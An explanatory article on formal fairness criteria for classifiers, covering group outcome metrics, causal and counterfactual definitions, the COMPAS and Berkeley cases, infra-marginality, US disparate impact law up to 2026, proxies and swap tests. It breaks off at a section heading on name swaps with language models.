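# Process-based and counterfactual criteria for fair classifier decisions

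## Group outcome metrics and the causal terms needed to go beyond them

A classifier is a rule that uses what an organisation knows about a person to make a decision or prediction, such as whether to grant them a loan or whether they are likely to reoffend. Researchers have proposed dozens of formal criteria for when such a rule is fair. Most compare results between groups, such as the share of men and of women who get a loan. A smaller set, the process-based and counterfactual criteria, concerns how the decision was made, such as which inputs it depended on or whether the same person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. These criteria developed partly in response to the group comparisons and take much of their vocabulary from the study of causation, so understanding them requires some knowledge of both.

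Most classifiers work in two stages. The first reduces what is known about a person to a single number, the score, and the second compares the score with a cut-off, the threshold. The score may be a carefully estimated probability or something much cruder. *Classification*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A person who scores above a threshold of 30 might be treated as at risk of diabetes. Moving a threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. A university that lowers its pass mark will admit more people who go on to graduate and also more who drop out.

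That university can serve as a running case. It scores applicants by an entrance test, T, and admits everyone with 65 or more. Write A for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions are not supposed to turn. It takes two values here, 0 and 1. Y is the outcome the university cares about, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would graduate, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for admission. In an ordinary year the university never learns whether the people it refused would have graduated. Suppose, then, that it once let everybody in and noted what the test would have decided. The counts are invented:

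| Group and decision | Would graduate (Y = 1) | Would not (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, admit | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A = 0, refuse | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A = 1, admit | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A = 1, refuse | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Each group has 150 applicants. The base rate, the share of a group with Y = 1, is 60% (90 of 150) for A = 0 and 40% (60 of 150) for A = 1.

### Four metrics from one table

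A group outcome metric compares decisions or errors between groups without looking at how anyone made the decisions. The simplest is **demographic parity**, under which every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "among those with". The university admits 100 of 150 applicants from the first group (66.7%) and 50 of 150 from the second (33.3%), so demographic parity fails. A looser version, which some authors connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law, requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher. This also fails, because the ratio is 0.5.

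Demographic parity makes no use of Y. When base rates differ it therefore rules out even a perfect classifier, which would admit 90 people from one group and 60 from the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that a perfect classifier always meets. **Equal opportunity** concerns only the people who would graduate. Their chance of admission, the true positive rate, must be the same in every group:

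P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The table gives 80 of 90 (88.9%) against 40 of 60 (66.7%). **Equalized odds** adds the same condition for people who would not graduate, whose chance of admission is the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates are 20 of 60 (33.3%) for the first group and 10 of 90 (11.1%) for the second. Both criteria fail, and the first group's future graduates and future dropouts are both admitted more often than the second group's.

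**Predictive parity** turns the question round. Among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome must occur at the same rate in every group. In the form that Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, give it, the condition covers both predictions:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

The university meets this condition. Of the applicants it would admit, 80 of 100 in the first group and 40 of 50 in the second would graduate, which is 80% in both. Of those it would refuse, 10 of 50 in the first group and 20 of 100 in the second would graduate, which is 20% in both. Some authors apply the condition only to positive predictions, so they compare the positive predictive value (PPV).

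So one set of decisions meets one criterion exactly and misses the other three by a wide margin, and no cleverer choice of students could fix this completely. When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold for a classifier that makes mistakes of both kinds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict from an identity that links the quantities within any group. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate, it reads:

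FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups share a PPV and differ in p, they cannot also share both error rates. If the university gave the second group the first group's true and false positive rates, 88.9% and 33.3%, about 83 of its 150 members would get in and about 53 of those would graduate, so the PPV would drop from 80% to 64%. Admission rates would still differ, at 56% against 67%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. If the scores are calibrated within groups, which is their version of predictive parity, the groups can have equal average scores among positives and equal average scores among negatives only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When base rates are unequal, demographic parity is incompatible with predictive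 parity, and it is compatible with equalized odds only when the decision carries no information about the outcome.

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, made the conflict widely known. A positive prediction here is the unfavourable one. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants above "low" risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, and on ProPublica's counts the predictive values are close, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.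 ProPublica replied that things look very different to the people wrongly classified. Chouldechova points out that because the recorded rates of reoffending differed, at 51% and 39%, predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error raised the overall two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica found in those rates remains.

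### Causal graphs and structural causal models

Every figure for the university comes from the eight cells of one table. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and protected attribute. They deliberately kept to these measures, since going further requires interpreting particular features or making assumptions about them. Criteria that concern how a decision is made cannot avoid this requirement. The eight cells hold no information about why the second group scores lower, or how much group membership affected any one applicant's test result.

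Causal graphs are the usual way to write such assumptions down. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving graduation aside, the university's graph is a chain:

A → T → Ŷ

Group membership (A) affects the test score, perhaps through the schools that people from each group attend, and the score determines the decision (Ŷ). A causal path follows the direction of the arrows, and every variable reached by such a path from A is a descendant of A. If the admissions office also considered group membership itself, the graph would have an arrow from A to Ŷ, adding a direct path to the indirect one through the test score. The graphs in the fairness literature contain no loops, so no variable causes itself.

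A graph records which variables influence which, without the amounts. A structural causal model fills these in. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and define it as a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of observed variables. U is the set of background factors, unobserved causes that nothing in V causes. F contains one equation for each observed variable, which produces its value from its direct causes and from background factors. For the university the two equations that matter are:

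T = 60 − 8A + U

Ŷ = 1 if T ≥ 65, and 0 otherwise

A also has an equation, which works like a coin toss. U in the first equation stands for everything else that affects a test result, such as preparation and sleep, and the 8 points stand for whatever holds back members of the second group. The model matches the table if U is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 21 in both groups. An applicant with A = 0 then needs a U of at least 5 to reach 65, which covers 16 of the 24 points in the range and gives an admission rate of two thirds. An applicant with A = 1 needs at least 13, which covers 8 of the 24 points and gives a rate of one third.

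The equations let us work out the effect of an intervention. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting the test score to 75 is written do(T = 75), and it differs from selecting the applicants who happened to score 75. No applicant with A = 1 can score above 73 in the model, so everyone observed with a 75 belongs to the first group. If the university instead gave every applicant a score of 75, half of the people with that score would belong to the second group, because changing a score does not change an applicant's group. In symbols, P(A = 1 | T = 75) is 0, while P(A = 1 | do(T = 75)) is 1/2.

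### Three steps to a counterfactual

An intervention of this kind describes a whole population. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for a particular person had some other variable been different, so it has to draw on what is already known about that person. Kusner and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both use Pearl's standard procedure, which has three steps.

The university refuses an applicant with A = 1 and T = 62. What would the applicant's score have been if A had been 0?

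1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence to infer the background factors. Here 62 = 60 − 8 + U, so U = 10.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with A = 0, and leave the other equations as they are.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the inferred background factors: T = 60 − 0 + 10 = 70.

The score would have been 70, above the threshold, so the university would have admitted the applicant. The usual notation for such a quantity is T with the subscript A ← 0, read as "T had A been 0".

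In this example the evidence determines U exactly. Often it only narrows U down, and the answer is then a probability. Suppose the mark is missing and the file shows only that the applicant has A = 1 and was refused. The refusal implies that U was below 13, so abduction places U between −3 and 13, with every value equally likely. Had A been 0, the applicant would have needed a U of at least 5 to be admitted. Exactly half of the range meets that condition, so the counterfactual probability of admission is 1/2. Skipping the abduction step would have given 2/3, the admission rate of the first group as a whole, because it would have ignored the refusal, which is weak evidence of a lower U.

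### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about data into three levels. One level is association, which covers how variables are related, such as what share of the second group gets in or how likely someone who passes is to graduate. We can answer these questions from a large enough sample of applicants without assuming anything about causes. All four group outcome metrics belong to this level.

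Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone took a particular action. Suppose applicants who took a coaching course score six points higher on average than those who did not. Paying for everybody's coaching might not raise scores by six points, because richer families may buy more coaching and also live near better schools, in which case part of the gap would exist without the course. To estimate the effect, the university needs either a randomised experiment or a causal graph it trusts that shows which common causes to adjust for. It cannot determine the graph from its records alone, since different graphs can fit the same records equally well.

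Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened to a particular applicant, require still more, since even a correct graph and perfect experiments may not answer them. Suppose an altered model keeps the university's equations for people with A = 0, but uses the score equation T = 52 + (18 − U) for people with A = 1, so that background factors that help one group hurt the other. Since U is spread evenly around 9, 18 − U has the same distribution as U. Both models therefore predict the same distribution of scores within each group, even in an experiment that assigns A. But their counterfactual scores for individuals can differ. For an applicant with A = 1 and T = 54, the original model gives U = 2 and a counterfactual score of 62, so the applicant would be refused. The altered model gives U = 16 and a counterfactual score of 76, so the applicant would be admitted.

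The altered model is implausible as an account of entrance tests, but rejecting it requires knowledge of how people come by their scores, because the scores fit both models equally well. Kusner and colleagues call specifying the equations "a strong assumption", and Tang and colleagues agree. The assumption matters because counterfactual fairness belongs to this third level. It compares a person's actual prediction with the one they would have received if their protected attribute had been different.

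### Distributive and procedural fairness

The remaining distinction, between distributive and procedural fairness, comes from moral and political philosophy and is older than the metrics and causal terms above. Distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what, and procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision. Tang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with admissions to a music school, where one person may care about how the committee produces its decisions and another only about who gets in. They call the second emphasis "substantive" and use "distributive" for the opposite of correcting past wrongs, but the distinction is the same. The four group outcome metrics are distributive, because two universities with identical tables of counts get identical results on all of them, however each one chose its students.

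## How equal outcomes can conceal an unfair process

Group outcome metrics depend only on counts, so an organisation can satisfy them by methods few people would call fair. It can also violate them while applying one sensible rule to everybody.

### Equal rates by coin flip

Suppose a lender predicts repayment better for one group than for another. In group 1 it approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so its true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.1. In group 2 they are 0.7 and 0.3, and equalized odds fails. Hardt and colleagues give a way to repair such a classifier without retraining it, using only its decisions, the protected attribute and some randomness. Here the repair leaves group 2 alone. In group 1 the lender picks half of the applicants at random, ignores the model's decisions about them and tosses a fair coin for each. The coin approves half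 of the people who would repay and half of those who would not, so group 1's rates become:

True positive rate: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

False positive rate: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

Equalized odds now holds exactly, but nobody in group 2 has gained anything. Of every 100 people in group 1 who would repay, 20 more are denied a loan. Two people in group 1 who would both repay can get opposite decisions even if their files are identical. If half of all applicants would repay and both kinds of error count equally, no other rule based only on the lender's yes-or-no decisions and group membership meets equalized odds with fewer errors. A lender with a continuous score can do better, and can usually achieve equal opportunity with one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds may still require some randomness, because there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same two error rates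 at an acceptable level.

Demographic parity is even easier to satisfy with an unfair process. The university that admits 100 of 150 applicants from one group and 50 of 150 from the other could equalise the rates by admitting 50 more from the second group. Of the 100 people it refused in that group, 20 would graduate. A university acting in good faith would look for those 20, but one acting in bad faith could pick 50 people who would drop out. Both choices satisfy parity, but after the bad-faith choice only 40 of that group's 100 students graduate, against 80 of 100 in the other group, and the university can cite this result when it goes back to refusing them. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a milder version in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates and the firms take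 less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues note that the same pattern can arise without malice when a classifier has little training data on one group.

Equalized odds at least blocks the bad-faith admissions, since admitting future dropouts raises the group's false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the lender loses money on every bad coin toss and can stop tossing only by learning to predict better for group 2, so the criterion shifts the burden of poor prediction from that group to the lender. This is a good reason for a regulator to favor equalized odds, but it depends on the lender being able to improve its predictions at a tolerable price. Until then, the lender cannot give an applicant rejected by the coin toss a reason for the decision.

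### Two causal stories behind the same numbers

Anyone who inspects the lender's procedure will find the coin. Even a plain formula poses a different difficulty, because its fairness can depend on how its inputs came about. Hardt and colleagues show this with two scenarios in which A and Y each take the values −1 and 1. In a lending version, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay.

In Scenario I, group membership is correlated with repayment for reasons that the lender's file doesn't record. An applicant with A = 1 repays with probability 0.88, and one with A = −1 with probability 0.12. The file includes a measure of past financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus standard normal noise. The most accurate score is R = A + X₂, which adds a point for applicants with A = 1 and deducts a point for those with A = −1.

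In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, X₃, and only wealth affects repayment:

P(Y = 1 | X₃) = 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃))

The most accurate score is now R = X₃, and the lender never considers the group at all.

The joint distribution of A, Y and R is the same in both scenarios, so every group outcome metric has the same value in both. In Scenario I, the odds of repayment start at e^(2A) and the financial record multiplies them by e^(2X₂), which gives e^(2(A + X₂)), or e^(2R), as in Scenario II. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that each group's scores also have the same distribution in both scenarios.

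One loan applicant has A = 1, a score of 1.5 and a 95% chance of repaying. Another has A = −1, a score of −0.5 and a 27% chance. In Scenario I they have the same financial record, X₂ = 0.5, and group membership accounts for the whole difference between their scores. In Scenario II the difference comes from wealth. To meet equalized odds, the lender subtracts A from the score in both scenarios, which leaves both applicants with 0.5. This stops the lender from using group membership in Scenario I, but in Scenario II it makes the lender use it, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination".

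Giving an auditor the whole file doesn't help much. Suppose the file contains wealth, financial activity and X₁, a stand-in for the group such as the language an applicant speaks at home, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂. Both causal structures also fit this file.

Hardt and colleagues published this as a limitation of their own approach but kept the approach, partly because outsiders often have only the scores. Their construction also implies that anyone who wants to treat the scenarios differently needs knowledge from outside the data about how people come by their wealth and their financial records. Group outcome metrics leave this knowledge out, and a causal criterion has to supply it.

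### Berkeley, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, so its decisions did not satisfy demographic parity. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined each department separately and found no significant differences between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

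At a hypothetical university, one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, each without regard to sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second, the university admits 52 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. This gap, which appears in the total but not within either department, is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Bickel and colleagues attributed the gap they studied at Berkeley to biases in the wider society and cleared the admissions committee of systematic discrimination.

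Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that comparing men and women within a department is misleading if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. He gave state of residence as an example, and preparation could have the same effect. If only exceptionally well-prepared women applied to a department, equal admission rates there could mean that it held women to a higher standard. The admissions example is popular in the literature on causal fairness, where most authors treat the comparison within departments as conclusive.

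In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) worked out what the records can establish, allowing for such a hidden common cause. Their test assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both sex and admission. If sex also has no direct effect on decisions, the share of all potential applicants that a department would admit is the same for men and women, and so is the share it would refuse. The fraction of men who applied there and got in cannot exceed the share it would admit, and the fraction of women who applied there and did not get in cannot exceed the share it would refuse. These two fractions therefore add up to at most 1, as do the corresponding fractions with the sexes exchanged. A sum above 1 would prove a direct effect, provided the assumption about unrecorded influences holds.

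Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities, in proportion to how plausible the data made them, and none broke the inequality. They conclude that fairness in this case is "undecidable", because models with and without discrimination both fit the records. The inequality is also very hard to break, because the sum can exceed 1 only if the fraction of all men who applied to a department and the fraction of all women who applied to it add up to more than 1. That is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments. The test could have detected discrimination only in an extreme case, so passing it is little evidence that there was none.

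### Infra-marginality

A fair rule can produce unequal rates even without hidden causes. Error rates and success rates average over everyone on one side of a threshold, including people far from it, but only the treatment of borderline people shows whether both groups face the same threshold. This problem is called **infra-marginality**.

A bank can equalize repayment rates between two groups by discriminating against one of them. For example, half the applicants in group A might have a 90% chance of repaying and half a 20% chance, while group B is split evenly among applicants with chances of 90%, 70% and 20%. If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 60% chance, its borrowers repay at rates of 90% in group A and 80% in group B. An auditor who compared those rates might conclude that the bank was being stricter with group A, although it applied the same threshold to both groups. If the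 bank then raises the threshold to 80% for group B only, it stops lending to applicants with a 70% chance, and the repayment rate becomes 90% in both groups.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this problem can arise in practice. They devised a test that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together, applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that comparing success rates alone could give misleading results. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extended the point to algorithms. If two groups have different risk distributions, a single threshold will in general give them different error rates, and equalising those rates requires treating equally risky people differently.

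How much this matters depends on how well the classifier separates people. If it could tell almost exactly who would repay, few people would be borderline and error rates would be low for everyone. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this with simulations in which the measured degree of infra-marginality stayed close to the classifier's error rate. In some of them, though, imposing a group constraint increased both. The objection is therefore weakest for very accurate classifiers, but predictions about human behaviour are seldom that accurate.

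### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden turned a case of infra-marginality into a general argument against treating these metrics as requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that everyone receives a coin at random and then goes, also at random, into room A or room B. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The algorithm takes the number on the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

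| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it seems perfectly fair, because it does not use the room, it relies on the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method would predict better. A criterion that a fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness. This argument rules out all of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers except calibration within groups, which requires that in every group, 60% of the people with a risk score of 0.6,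 for example, turn out positive.

*People are not coins*, a paper by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi that Hertweck (2023) summarises under the same title, objects to the coin example by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a typical risk score for a person rests on data about other people who resemble them. The paper holds that this difference matters morally, so fairness criteria that are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for such scores. Hedden has a variation that weakens this objection. It replaces the coins with any well-calibrated prediction of reoffending and again assigns people to the rooms at random. Error rates may still differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is still not unfair to anybody because of the room they are in.

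*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. It argues that a lack of calibration does not entail unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Hedden's argument holds up, but its conclusion is modest. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, influences people's features, and that real groups with equal base rates, unlike the two rooms, probably have similar distributions of risk. A large gap in error rates between such groups would need explaining. Hedden accepts that a violation may be prima facie evidence of unfairness and denies only that it amounts to unfairness.

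### What outcome metrics do well

That kind of evidence is easy to get. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical measures are relatively simple and usually need no assumptions about the underlying distributions. ProPublica could compare COMPAS's error rates for black and white defendants without knowing the formula or first settling on a causal graph.

Outcome figures can also reveal unintended harm. Carey and Wu describe a tool that American health systems applied to roughly 200 million people a year to decide who should get extra care. It used the predicted cost of treatment to measure how sick each patient was. Black patients tend to cost less because they face more barriers to care, so the tool ranked them as healthier than they were. Black people made up 17.7% of the patients it selected, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. An inspector looking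 for ill will, or for race among the inputs, could easily have missed the bias.

An organisation writes its own account of how it decides, and it can nearly always find a respectable reason for a requirement that excludes people it does not want. It has less control over who gets the jobs, which gives outcome measures an advantage over process-based ones. The advantage is limited, since *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) finds demographic parity particularly easy to game. The same survey recommends parity where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, because parity does not use them. A good score on a metric also does not guarantee a good result for people. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and real-world outcomes "nebulous" at best.

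### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law addresses both process and outcomes. **Disparate treatment** is intentional discrimination. **Disparate impact** is the disproportionate harm that an apparently neutral practice does to a protected group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs without showing that either had much to do with performance. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Tang and colleagues class disparate treatment as procedural and disparate impact as outcome-based.

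Computer scientists' definitions of fairness match the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact only loosely. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, criticize computer scientists for equating disparate treatment with using the protected attribute as an input, when the legal question is about motive, which an algorithm does not have. Much of a disparate impact case is about process, because showing unequal rates is only the plaintiff's first step. The defendant can then justify the practice by a legitimate business goal, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that goal equally well.

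The doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact can also conflict. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. Scholars disagree about whether the ruling also restricts fixes to algorithms, such as separate thresholds for each group.

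Since 2025 the federal executive branch has been abandoning disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, called the theory unconstitutional and directed agencies to amend their regulations, though Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that such orders generally do not change the law. The Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, and the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate impact regulations in January 2026, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule ended the "effects test" for credit from 21 July 2026. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule the same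 month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The main step in employment came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintended bias (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

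Disparate impact theory survives in statutes, state law and the courts. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the employment statute has not changed and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and lenders of every kind can face them under some states' laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, a decision Smith (2026) welcomed on behalf of a fair housing group in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National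 Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the new credit rule.

Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts unequal outcomes as a means to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, in a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). It allows liability only where they support a strong inference of intent, which is close to the evidential role that Hedden allows them. Organisations therefore have a practical reason to keep measuring outcomes, and Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025) advises recipients of federal funds to continue monitoring the effects of their programmes.

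## Ignoring the protected attribute, swapping it, and treating similar people alike

Under **fairness through unawareness**, a classifier is fair if it does not take the protected attribute, such as race or sex, as an input. The decision then depends only on the other inputs, so Ŷ = f(X). An auditor can check this from the list of inputs alone. The university in the running case passes because it uses only the test score.

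Kusner and colleagues note that researchers first proposed ignoring the protected attribute as a baseline, and that the criterion later won some support in its own right. Its weakness is that the remaining inputs can carry much the same information as the attribute left out. In their best example, leaving the attribute out creates unfairness.

### The red car

A car insurer wants to predict what each driver will cost it in claims. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Write U for aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, X for how red the car is, and Y for the cost of claims. In a linear version of the story:

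X = αA + βU

Y = γU

Suppose the insurer follows fairness through unawareness and fits Y to X alone by least squares. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Since A and U are independent, with variances v_A and v_U, this comes to:

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U)

The prediction is λX, which equals λαA + λβU. It depends on A even though the insurer never used A, so two equally aggressive drivers from different groups get predictions that differ by λα.

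Now suppose the insurer uses both colour and group. Rearranging the equation for X gives U = (X − αA)/β, so:

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

The two terms in A cancel, so the prediction equals γU. This fits the data perfectly, so least squares will find it. The insurer needs to know a driver's group to discount the part of the car's redness that reflects only taste.

As an example, suppose half the drivers belong to each group, U has mean 0 and variance 1, α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 100, and Y is measured in dollars a year above or below the average. The formula based on colour alone is then 50(X − 1), where 1 is the average redness. The formula based on colour and group is 100X − 200A.

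| Driver | A | U | X | True cost | Colour alone | Colour and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Lee | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| Max | 0 | 2 | 2 | +200 | +50 | +200 |

Kim and Lee drive alike, but under the colour-only formula Lee pays $100 more than Kim. Lee also pays the same as Max, who is far more aggressive, because their cars are equally red.

The cancellation depends on colour having no effect on accidents, so it does not show that insurers should always include the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues contrast this case with a city that predicts arrests from where people live. Race affects neighbourhood because housing is segregated, and neighbourhood affects arrests because the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. The second equation becomes Y = γU + θX, and a regression on X and A now reproduces the whole of Y, including a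 term θαA that comes from segregation and policing. Two people with the same U still get different predictions if they belong to different groups. Whether to include the attribute therefore depends on how the inputs and the outcome came about, which cannot be determined from the list of inputs.

### Proxies

In the insurer's data, a red car is a **proxy**, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refused or limited services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of color. Dwork and colleagues treat redlining as a form of discrimination through "redundant encoding", where an organisation replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They doubt that deleting the protected attribute can prevent this when a company holds months or years of someone's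 online activity. In one study they cite, researchers could use the stated preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

Traces of a protected attribute are just as hard to remove from free text. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether nine open-weight language models could infer a candidate's ethnic and cultural background from the prose of 620 résumés that lacked the usual identifying details. All the résumés listed the same languages, so that language skills could not reveal the candidate's background. When the remaining cues were prominent, the models reached the maximum score of 1.000, and they differed only when the cues were faint.

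Removing every proxy is seldom workable, because many proxies also carry information that the decision-maker has good reason to want. Car colour carries some information about aggressiveness. An insurer that removed both colour and group from this example would have nothing left to predict with, so it would charge Max and Kim the same.

### The swap test

A **swap test** changes only the stated or implied protected attribute in a file and checks whether the decision changes. If f(x, a) is the decision for someone with inputs x and attribute a, the rule passes the test for that person when f(x, 0) = f(x, 1).

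Economists used this method on employers long before anyone applied it to software. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). In a much larger study of the same kind, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. The overall gap was in the same direction but smaller, at 2.1 points.

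A formula that does not take A as an input passes every swap, so for ordinary classifiers the test adds little to fairness through unawareness. Like unawareness, it can accept a formula that charges people incorrectly and reject one that charges them correctly. If Lee's group is changed from 1 to 0 and the car is left as it is, the colour-only formula returns +50 both times and passes. The formula that uses colour and group charges Lee correctly, but it fails because its result changes from 0 to +200. The swap holds the car fixed, but if Lee had belonged to the other group, Lee would probably have owned a less red car.

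That difference separates a swap from a true counterfactual, but the terms are often confused. Google's *Fairness*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, uses "counterfactual fairness" for a comparison of two applicants who are identical except for their group. Under the definition applied to the university earlier, the refused applicant with 62 points would have scored 70 in the other group and been admitted. A swap leaves the score at 62, so the applicant is still refused and the test detects no unfairness.

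The test is more informative when the decision-maker reads free text, as recruiters and language models do. Names, pronouns and club memberships in the text reveal the attribute even if no field records it, and a list of inputs doesn't show whether the decision-maker uses these clues.

### Name swaps with language models

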